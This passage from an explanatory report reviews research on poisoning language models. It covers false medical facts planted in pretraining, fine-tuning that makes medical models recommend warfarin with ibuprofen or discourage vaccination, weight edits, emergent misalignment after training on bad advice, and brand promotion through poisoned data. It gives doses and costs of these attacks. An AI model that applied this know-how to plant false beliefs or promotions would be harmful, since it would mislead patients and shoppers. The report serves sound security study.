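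Answers tended to stay stable over a long stretch of training and then flip within a short one. When the model trained on only false passages, the shift became visible after about 1,000 training steps. Churina and colleagues put that at about 100,000 tokens, though the batch size they report implies up to a million. A developer who tests the hospital's model partway through an update could therefore find nothing wrong and still end up with a changed answer.

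### Where in the network the change sat

A language model processes its input through a stack of layers, each of which adjusts the previous layer's result. Churina and colleagues used a method called the logit lens to estimate which answer the model would favor if it stopped at each layer. At poisoning rates of 50% and above, the false answers overtook the true ones mainly in the last layers, about 25 to 36 in the 3-billion-parameter model. At the final layer, the average preference for the false answer was about 7.3 with only false passages, 4.5 at a rate of 90% and 1.5 at 50%. At 10%, the true answers stayed ahead by 3 to 4.

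The researchers then copied the state of a single layer from the clean model into the poisoned one just before it answered. This restored the right answer in up to 56.8% of the flipped cases and worked best in layers near the output. The more strongly a model preferred the false answer, the less the copying helped.

Churina and colleagues conclude that poisoning mainly disrupts the late steps in which the model settles on an answer, rather than overwriting knowledge evenly across the network. That is plausible, but the copying test can't show that the poisoned model still holds the true fact somewhere, because the repair comes from the clean model. Answers also tend to become readable only in the later layers of any language model, poisoned or not. Using the method as a repair requires a clean copy of the model, which a hospital could just use instead.

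The damage was also easier to detect than in the New York experiment. Scores on HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning, fell sharply at every poisoning rate, while the same amount of training on clean text caused only a modest drop. Scores on tests of truthfulness and harmlessness mostly held steady. The 7-billion-parameter models improved on a logic test, an odd result that suggests caution about all of these side effects. Training a model on only a few dozen facts is unusual, and a realistic medical collection might well do less damage to its other abilities.

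Churina and colleagues also found that common, concrete facts shifted more than specialized ones, which is evidence against the idea that rare drugs are the easy targets. Peng, Wu and Chen (2025), in *Swallowing the Poison Pills*, found the opposite in fine-tuning, where 200 poisoned samples raised errors by 53.6 percentage points on obscure topics and 34.9 on well-known ones. The results may differ because Churina and colleagues gave every fact the same mix of true and false passages, so well-known facts lost the protection they normally get from a large amount of accurate text.

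### The doses side by side

| Study | What the researchers planted | Dose | Size of model | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York University, as reported by Tangermann | False articles about vaccines | 2,000 articles, or 1 million of 100 billion tokens (0.001%) | Press accounts give none | Harmful content rose by 4.8% |
| Souly and colleagues | Gibberish after a trigger | 250 documents, or about 420,000 tokens (0.00016–0.0035%) | 600 million to 13 billion parameters | Backdoor worked at every size |
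| Zhang and colleagues | Gibberish after a trigger | 1 million of 100 billion tokens (0.001%) | 604 million to 7 billion | Backdoor survived chatbot training |
| Zhang and colleagues | 100 false or biased comparisons | 100 million of 100 billion tokens (0.1%) | 604 million to 7 billion | Planted answers won more often, by at most about 25 points |
| Churina and colleagues | False answers to 52 questions | 10%, 50% and 90–100% of the passages on those questions | 0.5 to 7 billion | Models gave the false answer 5–9%, 27–33% and over 55% of the time |

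The pretraining studies differ less in the number of poisoned tokens than in the percentage of poisoned data. If Zhang and colleagues spread their poison evenly over the 100 comparisons, each one got about a million tokens, the same as the vaccine articles and a little over twice what Souly and colleagues used for a trigger. Amounts of that order let an attacker reliably trigger gibberish, but when the aim was to change a model's beliefs, they changed some answers and left many unchanged.

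Researchers who implant false beliefs in AI systems to test their safety tend to use large amounts of text. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) generated 10,000 documents for each false fact they taught an 8-billion-parameter model by fine-tuning. They chose that number to produce a firm belief and didn't look for the minimum, so an attacker who would settle for an occasional wrong answer might need far fewer.

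Whether the share or the number of false documents matters more probably depends on the kind of attack. Any attacker needs enough documents for the model to learn the planted pattern, and the results for triggers suggest that this number hardly grows with the size of the collection. An attacker who wants to change how the model normally answers a question must also outweigh the accurate text on that question, which takes more documents as the amount of accurate text grows. None of these experiments tested both requirements together by planting a fixed number of false medical articles in increasingly large collections.

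Only nine accurate documents cover the hospital's rare drug, so an attacker could match them with nine forged articles. The need for a minimum number of forged documents may still protect patients. Even with no accurate text to counteract them, 100 documents were too few to teach a model to produce gibberish after a trigger. An attacker would probably have to write a few hundred, which would cost about a dollar at the New York team's prices.

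## What happens when a medical model is fine-tuned on wrong advice?

Wrong examples in fine-tuning can have a much larger effect than false text in pretraining, because a fine-tuning set may hold only a thousand examples and each one shows the model directly how to respond.

Yang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models*, measured that effect on advice about real patients. The team, from the US National Library of Medicine and the University of Maryland, took 1,200 discharge notes from MIMIC-III, a public database of anonymized records from critical-care patients at a Boston hospital. GPT-4 condensed each note and then wrote two answers to each of three medical questions about the patient, one normal and one harmful. The harmful answers had these aims:

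- discouraging COVID-19 vaccination
- prescribing ibuprofen together with warfarin, a combination that can cause serious bleeding
- ordering ultrasound, CT, X-ray and MRI scans whether or not the patient needed them

The researchers fine-tuned models on the answers for 1,000 patients and tested them on the other 200. They had used malicious instructions to get the harmful answers from GPT-4, but left those instructions out of the training examples. The fine-tuned models therefore learned to give harmful answers to ordinary questions, with no trigger.

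### Clean fine-tuning as the control

Any fine-tuning changes a model, so the team also trained a copy of each model on the normal answers. For GPT-4o, the share of test patients who got each recommendation was as follows:

| Recommendation | Before fine-tuning | After clean fine-tuning | After poisoned fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 vaccine | 88.1% | 99.5% | 20.4% |
| Dangerous drug combination | 1.0% | 0.5% | 60.2% |
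| Ultrasound | 43.3% | 49.5% | 97.0% |
| CT | 64.2% | 75.0% | 92.0% |
| X-ray | 60.2% | 71.5% | 98.0% |
| MRI | 29.9% | 45.5% | 97.0% |

The test had only 200 patients, so the 20.4% for the vaccine has a 95% confidence interval of about 15% to 26%, still far below 99.5%. The scan results are harder to interpret. These patients were seriously ill, and the clean model already recommended a CT scan for three-quarters of them, so some of the extra scans may have been defensible. Recommending an MRI for nearly everyone was not defensible, however. Yang and colleagues found cases where an attacked model suggested an MRI for unconscious patients with pacemakers, or ibuprofen for patients with kidney disease.

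The control matters even more for some of the open models. Before any fine-tuning, Llama-2 70B recommended the vaccine to only 8% of patients, often on the grounds that they were too ill. Clean fine-tuning raised that to 86.6%, while poisoned fine-tuning lowered it to 2.5%, a difference of 84 percentage points. Comparing the poisoned model only with the original would have shown just a small drop.

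The attack worked on all eight models in the main comparison, including PMC-LLaMA, which was already specialised in medicine. PMC-LLaMA followed instructions so poorly that malicious instructions alone got it to prescribe the dangerous combination to only 11% of patients, but poisoned fine-tuning raised this to 74%. The poisoned models behaved similarly on 200 patient summaries from published case reports, which are a different kind of text from the hospital notes they were trained on.

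Newer models were also vulnerable to poisoning in Yang and colleagues' tests, but they were sometimes more robust than older models and sometimes less. Yang and colleagues themselves describe them as no more robust. After poisoning, GPT-4o still recommended the vaccine to 20% of patients, compared with only 2.5% for GPT-4, and it prescribed the dangerous combination less often. But Llama-3.3 70B prescribed that combination to 94.5% of patients, more than any of the Llama-2 models did.

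### Medical exams hardly register the damage

The team then gave the GPT-4o models three standard sets of medical questions. MedQA and MedMCQA come from medical exams, and PubMedQA asks about research papers. The scores are percentages of correct answers:

| What the training answers covered | Training answers | MedQA | MedMCQA | PubMedQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccination | Clean | 81.9 | 73.6 | 64.3 |
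| Vaccination | Poisoned | 78.9 | 69.9 | 62.3 |
| Medication | Clean | 80.8 | 73.1 | 67.7 |
| Medication | Poisoned | 80.2 | 71.7 | 61.2 |
| Scans | Clean | 80.2 | 72.4 | 61.6 |
| Scans | Poisoned | 81.5 | 72.7 | 64.3 |

Yang and colleagues describe these scores as being on the same level. That is roughly right, but the vaccination model did get slightly worse. Its MedMCQA score was 3.7 points lower after poisoned training than after clean training. The standard errors of the two scores are 0.68 and 0.72, so if they are independent, the standard error of the difference is

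√(0.68² + 0.72²) ≈ 0.99,

and the drop is nearly four times that. The biggest gap in the table, 6.5 points on PubMedQA for the medication model, is less convincing, because the three clean models themselves differ by 6.1 points on that test. The poisoned scan model beat its clean counterpart on all three tests.

A hospital would have no unpoisoned version of its model for comparison. A MedMCQA score of 70% would not cause alarm, because clean models score only slightly higher, at 72% to 74%. Yet the model that scored 70% had stopped recommending a vaccine to most patients. Yang and colleagues also looked for signs of poisoning in the models' weights and in their answers to paraphrased questions, with mixed success.

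### The attack needed many bad examples

To find out how many poisoned examples the attack needed, Yang and colleagues trained models on mixtures of clean and poisoned answers. For every task and model, harmful recommendations became more common as the poisoned share rose. The effect leveled off at about 75% for CT scans and X-rays but kept growing for vaccination and ultrasound. The GPT models were somewhat harder to poison than the Llama-2 models, but Llama-2 70B was about as easy to poison as the 7-billion-parameter version. The team concludes that the attack takes a substantial number of poisoned examples, and that attacks on complex medical tasks need a higher concentration of them than the simpler attacks in earlier research.

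Clean data made little difference when Souly and colleagues fine-tuned models, but their clean examples never contained the trigger. In Yang and colleagues' mixtures, every clean example answered the same question as the poisoned ones, so in a set of 100 poisoned and 900 clean examples, nine out of ten answers to that question are correct.

The benchmark comparison used models fine-tuned only on poisoned answers, and the headline rates seem to come from models trained the same way. This fits the attacker Yang and colleagues have in mind, who fine-tunes a model and then offers it to others. These results are a poor guide to what an insider could do by adding a few wrong answers to a hospital's own training set. For that case, the low end of the dose curves, where little of the training data is poisoned, matters more.

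### An earlier test on breast cancer notes

Das, Tariq and colleagues (2024), in *Exposing Vulnerabilities in Clinical LLMs Through Data Poisoning Attacks*, had tried something similar on BioGPT, an older model trained on biomedical text. They trained one version further on 65,000 anonymized notes about breast cancer patients at the Mayo Clinic, a large US hospital group. They then used GPT-3.5 to write fluent training answers that included a wrong treatment. In one case, the poisoned answers recommended mesna, a drug that protects the bladder from some chemotherapy drugs, for unrelated side effects such as diarrhea.

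The poisoned models used the planted terms much more often than the clean ones. This is weaker evidence than the later study's, because the team counted how often a term appeared rather than how often the model recommended the wrong treatment. In one of their examples, the planted procedure appears only as a possible follow-up. They also had no control model trained on correct answers of the same kind.

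Das and colleagues say standard text measures barely distinguish the poisoned answers from clean ones. That is true for fluency, but a score for overlap with the reference answers fell from 1.00 to 0.73 in the version trained on Mayo Clinic notes. Someone with a list of correct answers would have had a fair chance of noticing the poisoning.

### Editing a false fact into the weights

An attacker with access to the model's weights can do without training examples. In *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks*, Han, Nebelung and colleagues (2024) planted false facts by changing about 1.1% of a model's weights, all in a single layer. The method treats the layer as a kind of lookup table. Its weight matrix *W* turns *k*, the model's internal code for a subject such as insulin, into *v*, a code for what the model associates with that subject:

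*v* = *Wk*

The attacker calculates a small change to *W* so that the same *k* leads to a false association, for example that insulin treats low blood sugar rather than high blood sugar.

The team tested this on 1,025 biomedical facts, using models of 6 to 8 billion parameters. After an edit, the model was much more likely to complete a sentence with the false fact, even when the researchers reworded the sentence. Its perplexity on other text didn't change, so a general check of its language ability wouldn't have detected the edit. In a separate test, the team edited Llama-3 8B with false statements related to US medical licensing questions. The edited model's answers differed from the original's 36% of the time. A different answer isn't necessarily wrong, so that figure doesn't measure medical harm directly.

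Editing and poisoned fine-tuning suit different attacks. Each edit targets one association, whereas Yang and colleagues taught their models a general way of treating patients. Han and colleagues report that editing worked better than fine-tuning, but they fine-tuned only part of one layer, and they trained it on the false statement itself. Their result is therefore weak evidence of how editing would compare with training on data from a thousand varied patients.

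### Harmful answers on other subjects

Yang and colleagues tested their poisoned models only on medical tasks. Other research in 2025 showed that training on bad medical advice can also make a model give harmful answers about subjects unrelated to medicine.

The first example involved computer code. Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on about 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code, and the model began giving malicious answers to questions that weren't about programming. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. A misaligned model behaves in ways its developer doesn't want, such as encouraging crime or expressing a wish to control people.

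*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) showed that wrong advice has the same effect. The OpenAI team had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance, and answer each question correctly, obviously wrongly and subtly wrongly. They then fine-tuned copies of GPT-4o on each set of answers and asked these copies 44 test questions, most of them unrelated to the training field.

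Training on wrong answers in any of the fields made the model broadly misaligned, while training on correct answers didn't. When a model trained on bad car maintenance advice was asked for ways to make money quickly, its first suggestion was to rob a bank. Subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong ones, which included telling people never to see a doctor. This difference may partly reflect the scoring, since models trained on the obviously wrong answers gave more absurd replies, which weren't counted as misaligned. Still, training on plausible errors isn't safe, and reviewers are most likely to miss them.

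In the New York University experiment, harm also appeared in medical subjects that the poisoning didn't target. A similar spread might explain this, but that team poisoned pretraining data rather than fine-tuning data, so the cause may be different.

### How often it happens

In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Turner and colleagues set out to produce emergent misalignment in small open models by training them on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous sports recommendations. Wang and colleagues report that Turner's team got models with as few as 14 billion parameters to give misaligned answers 40% of the time while staying coherent in 99% of answers. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026), a model trained on bad medical advice gave misaligned answers to questions outside its training field in 360 of 1,344 attempts (26.8%). The rates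 for models trained on bad finance and sports advice were 34.5% and 27.3%.

These rates depend heavily on the test questions. Health was the largest category in the OpenAI team's test, with 22.7% of the questions, so a model trained on bad health advice could score as misaligned partly by giving more of the same advice. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, built a larger test to deal with this kind of problem. Its 3,202 items cover eight kinds of bad behavior, such as deception and discrimination, and it leaves out items from the model's training field. It measures loss of ability separately, because a damaged model can give harmful answers simply by making mistakes.

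Domingues and colleagues fine-tuned eight open models on 13 datasets. Models trained on good answers to the same questions showed almost no effect, which confirms that the content of the answers causes the misbehaviour to spread. But two models with the same overall rate of misbehaviour could misbehave in quite different ways, so a hospital can't tell from a figure like 26.8% whether to expect deception, dangerous instructions or something else.

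Attempts to reproduce the effect have had mixed results. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found it consistently in only 2 of 12 open models, both with more than 200 billion parameters. That is hard to reconcile with the 40% rate in a 14-billion-parameter model. The form of the training data could explain part of the difference. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) rewrote bad medical advice as computer code and insecure code as advice, keeping the content the same. This cut the misalignment rate by about half on average. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) also reproduced the effect but found it sensitive to minor features of the data, including the length of the answers.

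The share of wrong training data matters too. Wang and colleagues mixed correct and subtly wrong health advice in sets of 6,000 examples and found mild misalignment once 25% of the answers were wrong. For code, the figure was 75%. An attack that changes the advice for one condition would probably stay far below these levels. In the earlier example of a downloaded dataset with 50 bad entries, only 0.5% of the data was poisoned. The hospital therefore shouldn't count on strange answers about other subjects to reveal the attack.

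The OpenAI team also trained GPT-4o on real human mistakes, such as wrong solutions to math problems. As long as the models stayed coherent, less than 1% of their answers were misaligned. So ordinary human error in a training set may be less likely to cause misalignment than wrong answers written by a language model, which are also the easiest kind for an attacker to produce in bulk.

### Has the model adopted a bad character?

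Wang and colleagues think the spread happens because a language model learns to imitate many kinds of people during pretraining, including cruel and dishonest ones. Training on wrong advice strengthens the model's tendency to imitate such people, because imitating them makes wrong advice more likely. Such people also lie, break the law and wish others harm, so those behaviors become more likely too.

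Researchers studied versions of GPT-4o fine-tuned on wrong advice using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a model's internal activity into features, many of which correspond to recognizable themes. They searched 2.1 million features for those that had become more active after the fine-tuning. The most important, which they named the "toxic persona," responds strongly to quotes from morally questionable characters. Artificially increasing its activity made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and reducing it made the misaligned models behave better. Its activity rose even when only 5% of the training answers were wrong, a level at which the test questions did not reveal any misalignment.

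A follow-up, OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, found that fine-tuning on bad advice also weakens features linked to the model's usual helpful manner. Restoring the most important of these brought the misalignment score below 1% in all the misaligned models the researchers tested.

Li and colleagues dispute the idea that the model switches to an evil persona. They argue that the bad behavior spreads mostly to questions that resemble the training data. For each test question, they recorded the original model's internal activity as a list of numbers, *h*, and compared it with the average for the training questions, *c*. The distance between them is

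*d* = 1 − cos(*h*, *c*),

which is zero when the two point in the same direction and grows as they diverge. The farther a question was from the training data, the less evil the answer tended to be after the bad training. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the rank correlation averaged −0.73, where −1 would mean that distance predicted the order perfectly. When the researchers simply instructed a model to play an evil character, they found no such pattern.

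The internal change caused by bad medical advice closely resembled the one caused by bad financial advice, with a similarity of 0.77 on a scale where 1 means identical. Its similarity to the change caused by insecure code was about zero. Removing the insecure-code change from a model trained on bad medical advice made that model worse.

This is good evidence against a single evil persona that takes over in every context. The OpenAI team's account could still hold in a weaker form, since their experiments show that the persona features can cause the behavior. Bad training might strengthen those features mainly for questions similar to the training examples. Li and colleagues used another AI model to rate evil, and its ratings matched people's only moderately (a correlation of 0.6), so the exact figures are somewhat uncertain.

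Their account suggests that, outside medicine, a poisoned medical assistant is more likely to give a harmful answer to an open-ended question, such as a request for advice about a family problem, than to a request to translate a sentence. This is because open-ended questions tended to lie closest to the training data in the medical, financial and sports datasets.

### Newer models

The models that Yang and colleagues tested date from 2024 or earlier. Li and colleagues, who studied how harmful behavior spreads, included Qwen3.5-27B, an open model released in 2026, and found the same link between distance and harmful answers.

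The newest closed models are harder for outsiders to study because their owners decide who may fine-tune them. *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026) used GPT-4.1, released in April 2025, because it was the largest frontier model that OpenAI let the public fine-tune. OpenAI's later flagship models could be more or less resistant than GPT-4.1.

### Repairs that leave the wrong advice in place

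A little correct training can reverse the broad misalignment. In OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025), 120 examples of secure code returned a model trained on insecure code to a misalignment score of zero. Correct health advice worked almost as well on the same model, leaving a score of 0.5% after about 140 examples. But the model repaired with health advice kept writing insecure code more often than the one repaired with secure code. Wang and colleagues suggest that training on a different subject mostly suppresses the broad misalignment and does less to undo the original bad behaviour.

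Some quick repairs may also be less thorough than they look. In *An Emergent Mirage*, a few good examples seemed to correct the models almost at once, but the apparent improvement was largely a side effect of differences in answer length. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites a study in which three common remedies reduced misalignment but left some that appeared only in particular contexts, including harmless ones.

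*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* recommends stopping training early. The models learned their task before they became misaligned, so in most cases stopping early prevented the misalignment from spreading while preserving more than 90% of their performance on the task. This helps developers whose training task is legitimate. But in a poisoned medical dataset, the task is to give wrong advice, so stopping early could produce a model that has learned the wrong treatment and behaves normally on everything else.

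## Can training data make a language model promote a brand?

Training data can make a language model favor a brand even if none of the data is false. Suppose the online shop adds a chatbot and fine-tunes it on example questions and answers. Many of the answers mention brush B when another brush would do just as well. The answers are good, but a chatbot trained on them will tend to mention brush B too.

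This happens because training raises the probability of each token that actually came next in the text. Let *p* be the model's probability of naming brush B at a point where an answer is about to name a brush, and let *r* be the share of training answers that name brush B there. If all other brushes count as one alternative, the average penalty that training tries to reduce is

−*r* log *p* − (1 − *r*) log(1 − *p*),

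which is smallest when *p* = *r*. If a seller raises brush B's share of those answers from 5% to 30%, a model that fits its data well will name brush B about 30% of the time.

The formula covers only contexts that the model treats as alike, but models often treat a wide range of contexts as alike. Wan, Wallace and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning*, fine-tuned models on ten sets of texts labeled for sentiment or abusive language. They added examples to five of the sets, tying the name James Bond to a positive label. They then tested the models on negative texts containing that name from 13 datasets the models had never seen, including product reviews and hate speech. Models with 3 and 11 billion parameters labeled nearly all of these texts as positive, and as few as 100 poisoned examples had a strong effect. Accuracy on ordinary texts didn't change.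 If the shop used such a model to summarize reviews, the summaries could turn complaints about the favored brush into praise.

### Mentions and preferences

A common measure of promotion is the mention rate, the share of answers that name the brand at least once. It means little unless it is compared with the rate for a model trained without the poisoned data, because that model will also sometimes mention a famous company.

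The other measure is a preference score. The researcher takes a sentence that favors one brand over another, such as "brush B lasts longer than brush A," swaps the two names, and checks which version the model assigns a higher probability. The score is the percentage of tests in which the version favoring the chosen brand gets the higher probability, so a model with no preference should score about 50%.

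A high score on either measure can overstate the promotion. A model can prefer the sentence about brush B in every test and still never recommend the brush, and a mention may not help the brand. One model trained to mention McDonald's gave the view that McDonald's is a terrible fast food chain as an example of an unpopular opinion, and this answer counts as a success for the attacker.

### Early experiments with fine-tuning

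Shu and colleagues (2023) describe the McDonald's model in *On the Exploitability of Instruction Tuning*. They started with 52,000 example instructions and answers and replaced between 1% and 10% of the answers with ones GPT-3.5 had written to include the brand. The instructions stayed the same, so there was no trigger. They used this data to fine-tune models from OPT, an older open family, with 350 million to 6.7 billion parameters. They then gave the fine-tuned models about 15,000 instructions from a different collection.

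The models mentioned McDonald's more often as the share of poisoned training data rose, and larger OPT models mentioned it more often than smaller ones. Fluent answers that included the name had a stronger effect than existing answers with the name inserted at random. Llama-2 7B, the newest model tested, was less affected than two older models of similar size as long as the poisoned share was 5% or less.

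Shu and colleagues also tried a lesser-known restaurant name, a web link and an invented brand. The invented brand had the largest effect. This fits the earlier point about invented triggers, since there is no clean text about a made-up name to offset the poisoned text. A new product might therefore be easier to promote this way than a famous one.

The researchers report that the attack barely changed the models' scores on standard tests, but this is weaker evidence of stealth than it seems. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge with four options per question, the clean 1.3-billion-parameter model scored 25.39% and the poisoned one 25.36%. Random guessing gives 25%, so poisoning could hardly have lowered the score. Some answers were also plainly odd, as when a poisoned model asked for famous Swedish companies listed McDonald's first, ahead of Ikea and Volvo.

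In *PoisonBench*, Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2024) applied the attack to preference learning, a later stage of training in which a model learns from pairs of answers that people have ranked. In 3% of the pairs in a public dataset, they worked a name into the preferred answer and added a short everyday question to the user's request as a trigger. They tested 22 open models, and their targets included Tesla, Starbucks and two political topics.

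For each model, they subtracted the clean model's mention rate from the poisoned model's rate when the trigger was present. These are some of the results for the two brands, in percentage points:

| Model | Parameters | Tesla | Starbucks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 0.5 billion | 3.4 | 8.6 |
| Qwen2.5 | 3 billion | 1.7 | 14.1 |
| Qwen2.5 | 7 billion | 3.8 | 77.7 |
| Qwen2.5 | 14 billion | 77.4 | 72.1 |
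| Qwen2.5 | 32 billion | 66.5 | 54.4 |
| Qwen1.5 | 14 billion | 64.8 | 97.5 |
| Llama-2 | 7 billion | 4.3 | 94.9 |
| Llama-2 | 13 billion | 11.1 | 25.2 |
| Yi-1.5 | 9 billion | 0.4 | 0.6 |

The same dose of poisoned data affected some models far more than others. The effect also varied by brand within a single model. Llama-2 7B hardly learned to mention Tesla but mentioned Starbucks in nearly every triggered answer. Fu and colleagues suggest that some models are more vulnerable because of differences in pretraining data, design and training method, but these can't explain a gap between two brands in the same model. The table has no margins of error, so some of the variation may come from chance differences between training runs.

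Without the trigger, most of the models mentioned the brands about as often as clean models did, but Llama-2 13B's Starbucks rate still shifted by 16 points. A trigger limits what a seller gains, because shoppers have to type it. Choosing an everyday phrase partly solves that problem, and the researchers found that the effect could also spread to triggers that weren't in the poisoned data.

Larger models were not reliably harder to poison. Susceptibility rose with size in the OPT models and in the models Wan and colleagues tested. Fu and colleagues found that it rose and then dipped with size in the Qwen2.5 family, but that the larger Llama-2 model was much harder to poison into promoting Starbucks.

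### Citroen or Renault: planting a preference in pretraining

In all of these experiments, the attacker could alter examples that directly teach a model how to answer. A seller who can only post on the web can influence the model only through pretraining, and the effect has to last through the later stages of training. Graf and colleagues, who estimated how many comments on web pages reach the training data, also trained models to test the effect of such comments.

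The researchers chose three pairs of rival companies: Citroen and Renault, Boeing and Airbus, and Pfizer and Moderna. For each pair, they wrote 60 short questions with answers that favored the first company, giving reasons such as safety, cost or comfort. They put 40 of these in the training data and kept 20 for testing, so a model couldn't score well just by memorizing sentences.

The team pretrained models of five sizes, from 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters, on web text in which 0.001%, 0.01% or 0.1% of the tokens were poisoned. They followed this with instruction tuning on clean examples of chat and safe behavior. They computed a preference score before and after this step. Clean models scored between 51% and 57%, and the table gives the number of percentage points that poisoning added:

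| Parameters | Before tuning, 0.001% | Before, 0.01% | Before, 0.1% | After tuning, 0.001% | After, 0.01% | After, 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 3.0 | 9.5 | 18.6 | 1.8 | 5.5 | 7.4 |
| 150 million | 4.7 | 16.0 | 20.1 | 3.1 | 5.3 | 5.6 |
| 260 million | 6.5 | 15.1 | 19.6 | 4.2 | 2.9 | 4.9 |
| 709 million | 11.1 | 17.6 | 20.7 | 1.5 | 2.7 | 0.9 |
| 1.3 billion | 11.2 | 18.7 | 19.0 | 2.3 | 3.3 | 2.6 |

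At the highest dose, the favored company's win rate rose by about 20 points in all the base models, whatever their size, from slightly more than half of the comparisons to almost three-quarters. In the larger models, the highest dose had little more effect than a dose of 0.01%.

At the lowest dose, 0.001%, the larger models seem easier to poison, but they were also trained on more poisoned text. Each model was trained on about 40 tokens per parameter, so this dose means roughly 26,000 poisoned tokens for the smallest model and 520,000 for the largest. Most of the difference disappears between models trained on similar numbers of poisoned tokens. The 65-million-parameter model at 0.01% and the 709-million-parameter model at 0.001% were both trained on between 260,000 and 285,000 poisoned tokens, and their scores rose by 9.5 and 11.1 points. With ten times as many poisoned tokens, their scores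 rose by 18.6 and 17.6 points.

In each of these comparisons, the poisoned share differed tenfold, but the effect was nearly the same. This resembles Souly and colleagues' result for backdoors. It is somewhat surprising for a preference, because real web text also contains opinions about Citroen and Renault. Perhaps little of that text addresses which is better, so the planted answers have few competitors.

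### How much of the preference survives tuning

Instruction tuning removed most of the effect, especially in the larger models. At the 0.1% dose, the smallest model kept 7.4 of its 18.6 points, or 40%, while the 709-million-parameter model kept 0.9 of 20.7, or about 4%. The largest model kept 14% at that dose, and 18% and 21% at the two lower doses, where its initial effect was smaller or similar.

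The brand preference that remained in the two largest models after tuning is hard to distinguish from noise. The test used 60 comparisons across the three pairs of companies, so a difference of two or three percentage points amounts to only one or two comparisons. More poisoned data also didn't reliably leave these models with a stronger preference after tuning.

The effect after tuning also depended on the format of the planted text. The results in the table come from text formatted as a labeled conversation between a user and an assistant, which a filter could easily spot. Graf and colleagues also tried simple question-and-answer labels and unlabeled plain text, which is closest to what people write in comment sections. All three formats worked about equally well in the base models at the 0.1% dose. After tuning, the unlabeled text had no measurable effect on the two largest models (differences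 of +0.1 and −0.3 points), while the question-and-answer version still added 2 to 3 points.

Some of this loss could come from a difference in test format. The researchers tested each base model in the format of its poisoned text, but the tuned models in a standard chat format. A preference could remain but show up less in an unfamiliar format. The results also don't show whether tuning erased the preference or hid it, and later fine-tuning on shopping data might bring it back.

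### Do large commercial models resist this?

If the share that survives kept falling as models grow, a preference planted through web comments would be negligible in a large commercial chatbot. Planting it would also be impractical. A planted comment is about 40 words, or roughly 50 tokens, so the lowest dose for the largest model takes some 10,000 comments. At the team's estimated inclusion rate, the attacker would have to try nearly 8 million pages to gain about 2 points after tuning.

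But the trend comes from five small models trained with one recipe, and it isn't smooth, since the largest model retained more of the effect than the second largest. Commercial models are far bigger and go through much longer training after pretraining. That extra training could remove what is left of the effect, or larger models could retain it in some way that small models don't.

However, Zhang, Rando and colleagues found that product preferences planted in models of up to 7 billion parameters survived chatbot training. Graf and colleagues used the same kind of measure and took their three pairs of companies from that study. Dose doesn't explain the different results, because the earlier experiment used about a million poisoned tokens per comparison, while Graf and colleagues' largest model was trained on 52 million about a single pair at the highest dose and still lost most of the preference.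 The studies used different tuning data and test formats, and either could be responsible.

Posting comments currently looks like a poor way to promote a product in a finished chatbot. Getting promotional answers into the fine-tuning or preference data looks much better for the seller, because the model then learns them during the stage that would otherwise weaken their effect. None of these studies measured how often a large model recommends the planted product when someone asks for advice, which is what a shopper would care about most.

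### One false abstract about a drug

In medicine, a company might want researchers to see its drug as a candidate for treating more diseases. In 2024, Yang, Xu and colleagues, in *Poisoning medical knowledge using large language models*, tested how easily one false abstract could bring that about. (They are not the Yang and colleagues who fine-tuned models on discharge notes.)

The target was a knowledge graph, a network in which drugs, diseases and genes are points and each reported relationship is a link. Software built the graph by extracting relationships from 3,818,528 medical papers. A second program learned from the links and ranked all 16,468 drugs by their relevance to a given disease. Scientists use such rankings to find existing drugs worth testing for new uses.

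The team's system, Scorpius, used ChatGPT to write an abstract that promoted a chosen drug, then used a smaller biomedical model to rewrite it. After the researchers added one such abstract to the millions of real ones, 71.3% of the tested drug–disease pairs moved from the top 1,000 to the top ten.

One document can do this much because a single sentence in one paper can create a link in a knowledge graph, whereas a language model has to be trained on a claim many times before its probabilities shift much. Most drugs have no direct link to most diseases, so the new link may be the only evidence there is. When the researchers added one false link directly, instead of through an abstract, the share of drugs in the top ten for the target disease rose from 1.9% to 64.3%. Rare and new drugs were especially easy to promote, but making one drug look relevant to every disease at once was much harder.

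The drug's ranking improved much less when the graph's owner screened new links strictly. A graph built from preprints, which are papers posted before peer review, was easier to poison than one of the same size built from reviewed articles. Larger and more varied graphs were harder to poison, but even the most complex one that Yang, Xu and colleagues tested was vulnerable under light screening.

The poisoning would mislead scientists, who would normally test a promising drug before anyone prescribed it. So the likely harm is wasted research and undeserved attention for a product. The harm would be more serious if the hospital's assistant presented the top ten to clinicians as treatment options. A medical chatbot could also promote a clinic, by referring patients to that one provider.

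### Logos in generated images

Image generators can learn to advertise from images, without any text promoting the brand. Most common generators are diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it step by step until the picture fits a written description. They train on images with captions. If an object keeps appearing in those images but the captions don't mention it, the model can learn to add it to any picture it generates.

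In *Silent Branding Attack*, Jang, Choi and colleagues (2025) planted logos in the training data of an image model. Their software blended a logo into training images where one might plausibly appear, such as on a bag, and left the captions unchanged. They fine-tuned SDXL, an open image model, on the altered images and then prompted it with ordinary descriptions that named no brand.

On a set of high-quality pictures, the logo appeared in 10.5% of the generated images when a quarter of the training images carried it, 25.6% when half did, and 45.0% when all did. An outsider could hardly reach such high proportions by adding images to someone else's collection, but someone who publishes a whole dataset for others to download could.

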